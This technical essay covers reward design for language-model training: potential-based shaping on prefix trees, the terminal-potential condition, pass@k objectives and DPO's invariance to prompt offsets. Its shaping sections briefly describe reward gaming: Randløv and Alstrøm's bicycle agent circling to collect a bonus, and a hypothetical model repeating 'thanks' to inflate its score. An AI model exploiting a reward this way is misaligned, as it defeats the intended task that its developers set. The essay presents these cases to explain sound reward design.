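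They note that tree-shaped processes are an exception, where any transformation of the return is possible, but give this little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not have the same effect in a different one. Both objections are weak when the only transition is to append a token, because that rule is completely known and is the same for every prompt. A developer can therefore replace R with √R.

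The same reply applies to what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction always to be *able* to return to the start state. They show that an ordinary reward can express such a task for any one transition rule, but not for all transition rules at once, except in trivial cases. In text generation, the reward only has to work for one transition rule. For instance, "Always leave enough tokens to finish the sentence" is a condition on the prefix and the length limit.

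Replacing R with another completion reward, such as √R, can't capture every form of risk aversion. Suppose the objective is the average reward minus twice the reward's variance, and a policy writes ba, worth 1, with probability p and otherwise ab, worth 0. Its score is p − 2p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0, −1/8 at p = 1/4 and 1 at p = 1. The expected value of any fixed completion reward is linear in p, so it can't fall and then rise as this score does, and therefore can't rank the policies the same way.

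Bowling and colleagues discuss a variance penalty in a process where chance first awards 0 or 1 and the agent then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what chance awarded, which requires remembering the award. They point out that adding the award to the state solves the problem. The agent can then follow the best policy, and a suitable reward can make that policy optimal, but no expected reward can match how the variance penalty ranks the other policies. Skalse and Abate argue that the whole ranking matters because training rarely finds the optimal policy, so a reward should also rank suboptimal policies correctly.

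### Success in any of several samples

Developers often let a model try a problem several times. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which never falls as p rises, though it isn't linear in p. For a single prompt with a fixed set of correct answers, training on the correctness of individual samples therefore doesn't conflict with pass@k.

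A conflict arises if the prompt is ambiguous. Suppose that only aa is correct for half of the users and only ab is correct for the other half. Every policy that writes only these two completions has an expected correctness of ½. With two samples, always writing aa still succeeds half the time, while the even mixture succeeds with probability 1 − (½)² = ¾. Pass@2 therefore ranks the mixture above both pure choices, and no R gives this ranking.

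Graded rewards create a conflict even without ambiguity. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies max@k, which scores a policy by the expected reward of the best of k samples. In the two-token example with its original rewards, a policy that always writes ba has a max@2 of 1, as does a policy that writes aa with probability about 0.29 and ab otherwise. An even mixture of these two policies has a max@2 of about 1.15, but any expected reward that ranked the two policies equally would rank their mixture equally too.

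*Pass@K Policy Optimization* handles this by drawing a group of samples for the same task and transforming their rewards together before an ordinary policy update. Each completion's transformed reward then depends on the other samples, so it is not a fixed function R(x,y).

Another approach treats all k answers as one outcome. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025), the policy produces k responses jointly and receives the highest of their rewards. The responses may depend on one another, so the policy can make them differ. For the ambiguous prompt, it can answer with both aa and ab and succeed every time, while the best independent samples succeed ¾ of the time. If the model writes both answers in a single completion, the first is part of the prefix when it writes the second, and the higher of their rewards is an ordinary reward on the whole completion.

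## Potential shaping on a tree

A completion reward fixes only the sum of the step rewards, so developers can spread it over the tokens in many ways. If the whole reward arrives with the last token, a model that has written a thousand tokens gets only one number as feedback on a thousand choices. Reward shaping adds extra step rewards to guide the learner earlier, but the learner may optimize for these instead of the original goal.

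The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the risk with a bicycle that must pass through four positions in a row to reach a goal. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal from the last position has a reward of 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then has a reward of 2 and a move back still has a reward of −1, so riding back and forth gains 1 per round trip. With no discounting and no time limit, doing this forever gives more total reward than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported similar behaviour in a more complicated bicycle task, where the agent got a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

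No state recurs in a prefix tree, so a model can't collect a bonus repeatedly by returning to the same state, but a poorly chosen bonus can still make a bad reply optimal. If a developer adds 1 to the reward for every "thanks" in a reply, the best reply may be "thanks" repeated up to the length limit.

### The shaping theorem

Potential shaping attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds the change in potential to each step reward:

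r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward earns an extra 3 and a move back loses an extra 3. A round trip then gains nothing from the shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the set of optimal policies. This holds for any potential and any transition probabilities, subject to a condition on final states. The reason is a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With γ = 1, the extra rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T are

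[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

No action affects Φ(s₀), because the process starts at s₀. If Φ(s_T) is zero, shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀).

Klassen presents a proof based on the Bellman equations, which also gives the shaped values. For every policy π,

Q′_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − Φ(s)

V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s)

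Q and V both fall by Φ(s), so the advantage Q − V stays the same, and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. In language model training, the penalty for drift doesn't depend on the reward, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's penalised score and preserves their ranking. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the policies with the highest expected reward, but it can change the best policy once there is a penalty. For example, doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty coefficient β.

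The formula for V′ also suggests that the most helpful potential Φ(s) is the highest expected return attainable from s. In the two-token example, Φ(x) = 2, Φ(a) = 2 and Φ(b) = 1, with zero for finished completions. The shaped reward is then 0 for starting with a and −1 for starting with b. After a, it is 0 for a second a and −2 for b, and after b it is 0 for either token. Each token's reward is now minus the amount by which it lowers the highest attainable expected return, so a learner that looks only one step ahead will write aa. A designer rarely knows these values in advance and has to estimate them. In a grid world Klassen describes, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8, the estimate is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

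Many training methods weight the update for each token by the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. If the potential is zero at the end of the text, shaping lowers this sum by Φ(s), whichever token the model appends to s. This is the same as subtracting a baseline, a standard way to make updates less noisy without changing their average. Shaping would not change the updates of an algorithm that already had exact advantages.

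*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse to the theorem. Without further assumptions about the process, any additive change to the reward other than potential shaping may make a suboptimal policy optimal. The proof has to allow for arbitrary transition probabilities, whereas text has only one transition rule. Knowing that rule does not make any other additive change safe on the prefix tree, as a short argument below shows.

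### The potential of a finished text

The telescoping sum leaves the potential of the last state, Φ(s_T). In an endless process with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, this term tends to zero because its weight γ^T does. A completion ends after finitely many tokens, so the term remains.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that nonzero potential at the end of a trajectory can change which action is optimal. From a state with zero potential, one action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so shaping favors the goal with reward 0 whenever γ is greater than 10/99. Grześ fixes this by setting Φ to zero wherever a trajectory stops.

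Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead. This doesn't work, because the sum then stops one step earlier and leaves Φ(s_{T−1}) − Φ(s₀). In the two-token example, suppose Φ(b) = 3 and all other potentials are zero. If the second token earned no shaping reward, ba would total 4 and aa would total 2.

With the correct condition, even the bonus for "thanks" becomes harmless. Let Φ(s) be the number of times the word appears in an unfinished reply, and let Φ be zero once the reply is finished. The model earns 1 each time it writes "thanks" and loses the total on the last token.

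One can think of the terminal condition as making up for a missing step. Klassen states the undiscounted theorem for processes that always reach a single absorbing state, where the potential is zero. If every finished completion led to one shared end state, as in one of Blondel and colleagues' formulations, the step from ab to that state would add a shaping reward of 0 − Φ(ab) and cancel the potential of ab. Training software normally stops at ab, so that potential remains uncancelled unless Φ(ab) is already zero.

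Grześ notes that without discounting, all terminal states can also share a nonzero potential C, since this adds C to every trajectory's return. With discounting, it adds γ^T C, which favours short completions if C is positive. The condition also applies to texts that the software cuts off. A prefix of 100 tokens must have zero potential if sampling stops there, but it can have any potential once the limit rises to 200.

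Potentials that preserve the ranking of policies can still differ in how well they guide learning. With γ = 1, raising the potential of every unfinished prefix by c changes only the reward for the last step, which falls by c. Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial Q-values, and that shifting the potential by a constant can increase that benefit. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) applies this to robot tasks, where a model that compares camera images supplies the potential. Reaching the goal earns 1, and they keep the potential below 0.9 so that the final step still has a positive reward.

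### Equal returns up to an offset

On a prefix tree, potential shaping has an exact description in terms of finished completions. Let r₁ and r₂ be two step rewards with γ = 1, and let G₁(x,y) and G₂(x,y) be their returns. The following two statements are equivalent:

- For some potential Φ that is zero at every finished completion, r₂(s,a) = r₁(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step.
- For some prompt-only offset f(x), G₂(x,y) = G₁(x,y) + f(x) for every prompt and completion.

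The telescoping sum proves that the first statement implies the second, with f(x) = −Φ(x). To prove the other direction, we construct the potential from the difference between the two rewards:

1. Let d(s,a) = r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a).
2. For each prefix s, let D(s) be the sum of d over the steps from the prompt to s. Only one path leads to s, so this sum has only one possible value. At the prompt, D(x) = 0.
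3. Define Φ(s) = D(s) − f(x).
4. Appending a to s adds d(s,a) to D, so Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = d(s,a), as required.
5. At a finished completion, D equals G₂(x,y) − G₁(x,y), which is f(x), so Φ is zero.

No other potential works. Its value is zero at the completions, and the differences d then determine it at every earlier prefix.

We can check the construction on the rewards that give each token the negative of its loss. Their returns are 0 for aa, −2 for ab, −1 for ba and −1 for bb. These are the original rewards minus 2, so f(x) = −2. The first token a has d = 0 and the first token b has d = −1. The construction therefore gives Φ(x) = 0 + 2 = 2, Φ(a) = 0 + 2 = 2 and Φ(b) = −1 + 2 = 1, which are the potentials we started with.

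Any way of spreading a completion reward over the tokens is therefore potential shaping, provided that the step rewards still add up to R(x,y). This holds whether a person assigns the step rewards by hand or a neural network produces them, even if no potential was used to choose them. But if a method rewards good intermediate steps without subtracting those rewards later, it usually changes the totals by different amounts for different completions, which changes the task.

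The converse of the shaping theorem also has a short proof on a tree. Suppose that adding a step reward F preserves the set of optimal policies for every original reward. If the original reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone. All completions of a prompt must then have the same total F, and by the equivalence, F is potential shaping. Therefore, even when transitions are known to only append tokens, no other additive term preserves the set of optimal policies for every reward.

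A term that is not potential shaping can still leave the best policy unchanged for a particular reward. In the two-token example, raising R(bb) from 1 to 1.5 leaves aa as the best completion. But it changes the ranking of other policies, since always writing bb is now better than always writing ba. With a penalty for drift, it also changes the best policy, which already gave bb some probability and now gives it more.

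### What happens without the terminal condition

If potentials can take any value at finished completions, every step reward on the tree becomes a shaping term. Let Φ(s) be the total reward collected on the way from the prompt to s. Then

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = r(s, a)

because the reward collected up to s′ is the reward collected up to s plus the reward for the last token. Two completely unrelated step rewards then differ by "shaping", and so do R and −R, which have opposite aims. The formula alone guarantees nothing here. All of the protection comes from the terminal condition.

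The two-token example shows both cases. In the middle column of rewards below, Φ(a) = Φ(b) = 1 and every other potential is zero. In the last column, the only nonzero potential is Φ(ab) = 3, which violates the terminal condition.

| Step or total | Original | Φ(a) = Φ(b) = 1 | Φ(ab) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First token b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second token a, after a | 2 | 1 | 2 |
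| Second token b, after a | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Second token a, after b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second token b, after b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total for aa** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for ab** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total for ba** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for bb** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Potentials on unfinished prefixes move reward between the two tokens without changing any completion's total reward. The potential on ab, which is a finished completion, raises its total from the lowest to the highest.

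This mistake is easy to make. A developer may train a network to score how promising a partial text is and use its scores as potentials. The network isn't constrained to output zero when the text ends, so the software has to replace the final score with zero. Otherwise, the network's score for the finished text becomes part of the reward.

### Counting the free choices

The equivalence also follows from counting dimensions. The two-token tree has six edges, so six numbers specify a step reward. The terminal condition fixes the potentials of the four finished completions, leaving those of x, a and b free. Different choices of these three potentials give different shaping terms, so shaping accounts for three of the six dimensions. The remaining 6 − 3 = 3 dimensions correspond to the four totals up to a common constant, which have 4 − 1 = 3 dimensions. If the totals must stay exactly the same,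 Φ(x) must be zero, which leaves two free potentials and 6 − 2 = 4 dimensions, one for each total.

The count works for any prefix tree. A tree with m unfinished prefixes, including the prompt, and n finished completions has m + n states and therefore m + n − 1 edges. Subtracting the m free potentials leaves n − 1 dimensions, one fewer than the number of totals. The larger tree described earlier, in which the model can end the text at any step, has 13 edges and seven unfinished prefixes, which leaves six dimensions for the seven totals up to a constant.

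Without the terminal condition, all seven potentials of the two-token tree are free. Adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the shaping term, so they contribute 7 − 1 = 6 dimensions. Step rewards on this tree also have six dimensions, which is another way to see that every step reward is then a shaping term.

### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to carry a stone up a hill against gravity depends on the starting and ending heights, not the route. Physicists call such a force conservative, and it is always the gradient of some potential, up to sign. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops a version of this theory for decision processes, in which states are the nodes of a graph and possible transitions are its edges. A potential assigns a number to each node, and a reward assigns a number to each edge. The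 gradient of a potential is the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The return of a trajectory corresponds to a line integral, which sums a force along a path.

They use two definitions of a conservative reward:

- A reward is *finitely conservative* if any two finite trajectories with the same start, end and length have the same return.
- A reward is *conservative* if any two infinite trajectories with the same start have the same return.

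On a tree, two different paths from one prefix never reach the same state, so every step reward is trivially finitely conservative. To apply the stronger definition to text, we can let each finished completion loop to itself forever with zero reward. A reward is then conservative only if all completions of a given prefix have the same return after that prefix. In the undiscounted case, by the equivalence above, these rewards are exactly the shaping terms with zero potential at finished completions.

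Jenner and colleagues give an example where the two definitions differ. Two endless paths start at 0, one through the positive integers and the other through the negative integers. Each state has only one path leading to it, so every reward is the gradient of some potential. But adding a reward that is higher on the positive path can change the optimal policy by making an agent prefer that path. The potential can grow without limit, and its final term need not approach zero. In text generation, the length limit rules out endless growth, but a nonzero potential at the end of a completion can also change the optimal policy.

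Their main results assume endless trajectories and γ below 1. Under these assumptions, the terminal condition follows from the loops. A loop at a finished completion has the shaping reward γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ. A finished text earns nothing more, so this reward must be zero, and therefore Φ must be zero. At γ = 1, the loop's shaping reward is zero whatever Φ is, so one has to impose the condition separately. This agrees with Grześ's observation that requiring zero shaping reward *in* a goal state does not prevent that state's potential from causing problems.

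Jenner and colleagues also strengthen the converse by Ng and colleagues, whose proof assumes no knowledge of the transitions, so that any state might lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues prove that the converse holds if any two states that can follow the same state can be reached from it by different actions. Text meets this condition because each possible next prefix has its own token.

Some extensions of shaping add nothing on a tree. Jenner and colleagues rederive versions in which the potential also depends on the step number or on the most recent transition. A prefix already determines its own length and last token, so these potentials are ordinary functions of the prefix.

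Finally, they propose choosing the reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares to represent each family of rewards that differ by shaping. On a tree with unrestricted terminal potentials, this rule always selects the zero reward, since all step rewards belong to one family. It no longer does so if we hold the terminal potentials at zero and weight all edges equally. In the two-token example, the smallest sum of squares comes from Φ(x) = Φ(a) = Φ(b) = 1. Both first tokens then earn 0, and the second token earns 1 for aa, −1 for ab, and 0 for ba and bb, so the reward is nonzero only where the choice of token affects the result.

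### Which results need a tree

The equivalence between shaping and offsets holds in any deterministic process in which every trajectory ends, even if paths merge, but the proof has to build the potential backward from the terminal states. For a reachable state s, let Φ(s) be minus the sum of d over any path from s to a terminal state. All such paths have the same sum. If two of them differed, prepending the same path from a starting state to s would give two complete trajectories with different offsets, but we assumed a single offset for each starting state. This potential is zero at terminal states and satisfies Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = d(s,a). Skalse and colleagues prove related results for discounted processes in general, including those with random transitions.

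Two other facts do depend on how paths merge. The first is that every step reward is a gradient without the terminal condition. This holds for the states reachable from a prompt exactly when no two paths merge, because a gradient must give equal returns to any two paths with the same start and end. If the state records only the number of tokens and the number of a's, then ab and ba merge but have rewards 0 and 1, so the example's step reward is not the gradient of any potential.

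Jenner and colleagues measure such a conflict with a discrete version of curl. They define a diamond as a pair of two-step paths with the same start and end, and its curl as the difference between the paths' returns. For ab and ba, the curl is 0 − 1 = −1. If any two steps from the same state can be completed to a diamond, a reward with zero curl is conservative. In a prefix tree, two different paths never form a diamond, so the curl is zero for every step reward and gives no information about the optimal policy.

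Step rewards can also produce any completion reward. This fails exactly when two paths merge in a state from which the process can still finish in more than one way. If the state records only the number of tokens written, the returns must satisfy G(aa) + G(bb) = G(ab) + G(ba), as in the earlier task of choosing different actions. The rewards in the two-token example violate this, since 2 + 1 ≠ 0 + 1. If ab and ba merge only at the end, their last steps start from different states and can have different rewards, so the four returns can take any values.

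The same count as before separates the three cases:

| What the state records | Step rewards | Free potentials | Dimensions left | Totals up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prefix | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The number of tokens and the number of a's | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The number of tokens | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If the state is only the number of tokens, the step rewards have one dimension too few to represent every completion reward. The equivalence still holds for the completion rewards they can represent.

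### Discounting

With γ below 1, the equivalence on a tree needs only a small change. Let D(s) be the discounted sum of the differences d up to a prefix s that contains t generated tokens, and define

Φ(s) = (D(s) − f(x)) / γ^t

Substituting this into γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives d(s,a), and Φ is still zero at finished completions. The division is possible because a prefix determines its own length. If paths of different lengths merged in one state, this formula might assign that state two potentials.

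With discounting, moving a reward to a later token without changing the return requires increasing the reward exponentially with the distance moved. For γ = 0.99, one unit of reward moved a thousand tokens later must become 1/0.99^1000, or about 23,000 units. For γ = 1, it remains one unit.

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) stress in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the shaping term must use the same discount factor as the learner. A mismatch leaves part of every intermediate potential in the total. Suppose the two-token example has Φ(a) = 20 and all other potentials zero, and that the shaping term uses 0.9 while the learner uses 1. The shaping term adds 0.9 · 20 = 18 when the first token is a and subtracts 20 at the next token, so every completion that starts with a loses 2. The total for aa falls to 0, below the 1 that ba and bb earn.

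### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential usually changes as training continues. Devlin and Kudenko prove that this doesn't alter the optimal policy if the shaping term uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the learner reached s and s′. The sum still telescopes, because the number the learner gains on entering a state is the same number it loses on leaving. Suppose a model enters the prefix a when Φ(a) = 1, and the software then changes Φ(a) to 5 before the next token. Subtracting the old value gives 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the new one gives 1 − 5 = −4, a penalty on every completion that starts with a.

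Their proof sums over infinitely many steps, so it has no final potential term. Grześ's condition still applies to finite trajectories, and he notes that his analysis also covers changing potentials.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The learner lost 1 per step and earned 100 at the goal. In one version, each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the learner entered it. In another, the random potentials tended to encourage movement away from the goal. In averages over 100 runs, the learner still found the 41-step route in both versions, but it learned more slowly than without shaping. This contradicted an earlier view that the learner can't converge until the potential does. The maze was small enough for a table of Q-values, so the experiment confirms the algebra but is weak evidence of how much a bad potential would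 slow a large neural network.

Shaping is also no longer equivalent to setting initial Q-values when the potential changes during training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with a fixed shaping potential makes the same updates as an unshaped learner with that potential added to its initial Q-values. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no choice of initial values can reproduce a potential that changes later, because initial values can't contain information that arrives during training.

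For language models, it is simplest to update the potential between batches and score each completion with a single version of it. Shaped returns stored from earlier rounds may then not be comparable with new ones. If Φ(x) is 0 in one round and 3 in the next, aa has a shaped return of 2 in the first round and −1 in the second. Comparing returns directly would rank an old ba, with a return of 1, above a new aa. In their 2026 robot experiments, Müller and Kudenko avoid mixing versions by recomputing all stored shaping rewards whenever they retrain the potential. Holding Φ(x) at zero would also keep the totals comparable, but the rewards for individual tokens would still come from different potentials.

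The potential of a prefix also must not depend on the token that the model chooses next. Suppose the software sets Φ(a) after the second token is chosen, to 3 if that token is a and to 0 if it is b. The totals for aa and ab are still 2 and 0. But an algorithm that credits each token only with the rewards from that token onwards assigns 2 − 3 = −1 to the second token in aa and 0 to the second token in ab, so it learns to prefer ab to aa.

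## Why DPO ignores reward offsets that depend only on the prompt

On a prefix tree, potential shaping changes the total reward of every completion of a prompt by the same amount. Comparing two completions of that prompt can't reveal this offset, because it changes both scores equally. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model because this offset is the only part of the reward that the comparisons can't determine, and it has no effect on the best policy.

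### From a reward to its best policy

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues start from the standard objective, expected reward minus a penalty for drift. For one prompt, the score of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · [R(x,y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Now define a particular policy π*, which multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

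π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over all completions, so it depends on the prompt but not on any one completion. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(x,y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

and substituting this into the score gives

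J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy and its score is β log Z(x). The formula for π* was known before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge.

In the two-token example with β = 1, Z(x) = (e² + 1 + e + e)/4 ≈ 3.46 and log Z(x) ≈ 1.24:

| Completion | Reward R | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | log(π*/π_ref) |
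|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ab | 0 | 0.25 | 0.07 | −1.24 |
| ba | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| bb | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |

The best policy scores 1.24, compared with 1 for the reference model and 0.61 for always writing aa. Each number in the last column is the reward minus 1.24.

### From the policy to a training loss

For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over more completions than any computer could list. DPO avoids computing it:

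1. Write the reward of each of two completions as β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x).
2. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels.
3. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is therefore σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))).
4. Replace π* with the model in training, π_θ, and adjust its parameters θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

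For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) )

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the implicit reward. In the table, the implicit rewards of aa and ba differ by 0.76 + 0.24 = 1, so the predicted preference for aa is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the same as with the original rewards.

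Training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and every predicted preference is 1/2. Each update raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

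"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compared DPO with two-stage training, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the reinforcement learning stage, on a task where the true reward was available. A model continued the openings of film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive the result was. Over 22 training runs of the various methods, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. DPO and PPO have the same objective, so DPO's advantage must come from optimizing it better. The experiment used GPT-2-large, a small model by current standards.

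### Rewards that differ by an offset

Rafailov and colleagues define two completion rewards as equivalent if they differ by an offset that depends only on the prompt, R′(x,y) = R(x,y) + f(x). They prove three results about equivalent rewards.

*Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities.* This also holds for rankings of several replies under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry. An annotator picks the best reply with probability proportional to exp R, then picks the next best from the remaining replies in the same way, and so on. In the two-token example, the ranking aa, ba, ab has probability

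e²/(e² + e + 1) · e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.49

Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies every exponential by exp f(x), which cancels in each fraction.

*Equivalent rewards have the same best policy.* The offset multiplies both exp(R/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so π* stays the same.

Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives every completion a positive probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces an implicit reward. If two implicit rewards in the class differed by f(x), their policies' probabilities would differ by the factor exp(f(x)/β) for every completion of the prompt. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the factor must be 1 and the two rewards must be equal.

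DPO therefore loses no generality by considering only implicit rewards. The implicit reward in each class has Z(x) = 1, so the best attainable score after the penalty is zero for every prompt. In the example, the offset is f(x) = −1.24, which corresponds to potential shaping with a potential of 1.24 at the prompt.

The converses of the first two results are also true. The log odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards, so two reward functions that give the same preference probabilities within every prompt can differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. Two reward functions with the same optimal policy π* both equal β log(π*/π_ref) plus a function of the prompt, so they also differ only by such an offset.

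### What different kinds of data determine

Skalse and colleagues group together rewards that yield the same object, which can be anything computed from a reward, such as its best policy. They call this grouping the invariance partition. If the object is a source of data, even unlimited data can't distinguish the rewards within a group. Any reward in a group will do when the object is what the developer ultimately wants. The data are therefore sufficient if any two rewards that yield the same data also yield the same desired result.

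Two-stage training requires only that any reward model that reproduces the preference probabilities leads to the right policy. DPO also requires the reverse, that the policy determines the preference probabilities, because otherwise we could not write the loss in terms of the policy.

The reverse condition fails without the penalty for drift. The best policy in the two-token example would then always write aa. Many rewards have that best policy but imply different probabilities that an annotator prefers ba to ab. With the penalty, the best policy gives every completion some probability, and the ratios between these probabilities show how far apart the completions' rewards are.

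Skalse and colleagues do not discuss language models, but three of their theorems are relevant here:

- The exact returns of all complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping with zero potential at the initial states.
- Bradley-Terry preferences between all complete trajectories determine it up to potential shaping with the same potential k at every initial state.
- The best policy with an entropy bonus determines it up to potential shaping with any potentials, and S′-redistribution, which has no effect when each action has only one possible next state.

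The first two theorems also do not determine the rewards of unreachable transitions, but a prefix tree has no such transitions if every prompt can occur.

Applying the third theorem to DPO takes one more step, because DPO penalises drift from a reference model instead of rewarding entropy. The two objectives differ only by the step reward β log π_ref(a | s), which cancels in the difference between any two rewards. (Skalse and colleagues use β for the inverse temperature, which is 1/β here.) For text with γ = 1, the result also follows directly from the formula for π*, since shaping on the tree is equivalent to adding a prompt-only offset to the returns.

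The last column of this table gives the number of dimensions left undetermined for two prompts that each have a two-token tree, with 12 step rewards in total:

| What is known | What remains undetermined for text | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Every completion's return | How each return is spread over the tokens | 4 |
| Preferences between all completions, including those of different prompts | The spread over tokens, and one constant for all prompts | 5 |
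| Preferences between completions of the same prompt | The spread over tokens, and one offset for each prompt | 6 |
| The best policy with the penalty | The spread over tokens, and one offset for each prompt | 6 |

The last two rows agree, which is why a policy can stand in for a reward model. Skalse and colleagues state in an appendix that when rewards depend only on the state and action, preferences between trajectories have the same invariances as a class of policies with similarly softened choices. This does not fully hold with several initial states, because the preferences then leave only one shared constant undetermined, while the policy leaves one for each initial state. The agreement is exact if we treat each prompt as a separate process with a single initial state, as DPO does by comparing only replies to the same prompt.

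Neither kind of preference reveals how the reward is spread over the tokens, but Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between *fragments* of trajectories can. If annotators could compare a single step with no step at all, the log odds would equal that step's reward. This assumes that people judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it, not by where it might lead.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

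When preferences cover all pairs of trajectories, the proof uses one trajectory as a reference point. The log odds of each comparison with it give the difference between the two returns, so only the reference trajectory's return remains unknown. If annotators compare only replies to the same prompt, each prompt needs its own reference point and so has its own unknown constant.

Suppose a second prompt x′ has the same tree as x, but every completion earns 3 more: 5 for aa, 3 for ab, and 4 for ba and bb. The preferences between completions are the same for both prompts, and so is the best policy. DPO therefore learns the same implicit rewards for both. These rewards predict that an annotator would prefer aa in reply to x (0.76) to ab in reply to x′ (−1.24) with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. But the true rewards are 2 and 3, so the annotator would actually prefer ab with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

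Comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another, often enough to measure the probability that annotators prefer the first, would fix the offset between the two prompts. For a thousand prompts, 999 such comparisons that link them all would leave only one unknown constant, shared by every prompt. But annotators would face odd questions, such as whether a recipe is a better answer to its request than a proof is to its problem, and their choices might not follow one common scale. Knowing the offsets also wouldn't change the best policy, because a model can't choose which prompt it receives.

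The offsets do matter when someone uses the scores for another purpose. A developer might discard every training example that scores below some threshold, or look for a model's weaknesses in the prompts with the lowest scores. An implicit reward above zero means only that training made a completion more probable than it was under the reference model. Even if every completion of an easy prompt is good, some must have negative implicit rewards unless training left the policy unchanged.

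An ordinary reward model trained on same-prompt pairs has the same limitation, because adding f(x) to its scores doesn't change its loss. Its network shares parameters between prompts, so it produces a particular offset for each, and these offsets might be informative, but the comparisons provide no direct evidence that they are.

### Means and standard deviations

Developers often normalise rewards before reinforcement learning, for example by subtracting each prompt's mean reward under a fixed distribution. This offset depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work either did this or subtracted the score of a human-written completion, which they regard as a rough, single-sample estimate of β log Z(x). DPO's implicit reward already has this term subtracted, so it needs no separate baseline.

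If the mean reward is computed from the K completions sampled in the current batch, it depends slightly on the completion being scored. On average, this multiplies the reward's contribution to the update by (K − 1)/K, or 7/8 for eight samples. If the drift penalty is a separate term, this changes the best policy in the same way as multiplying β by 8/7. Averaging only the other samples' rewards avoids this.

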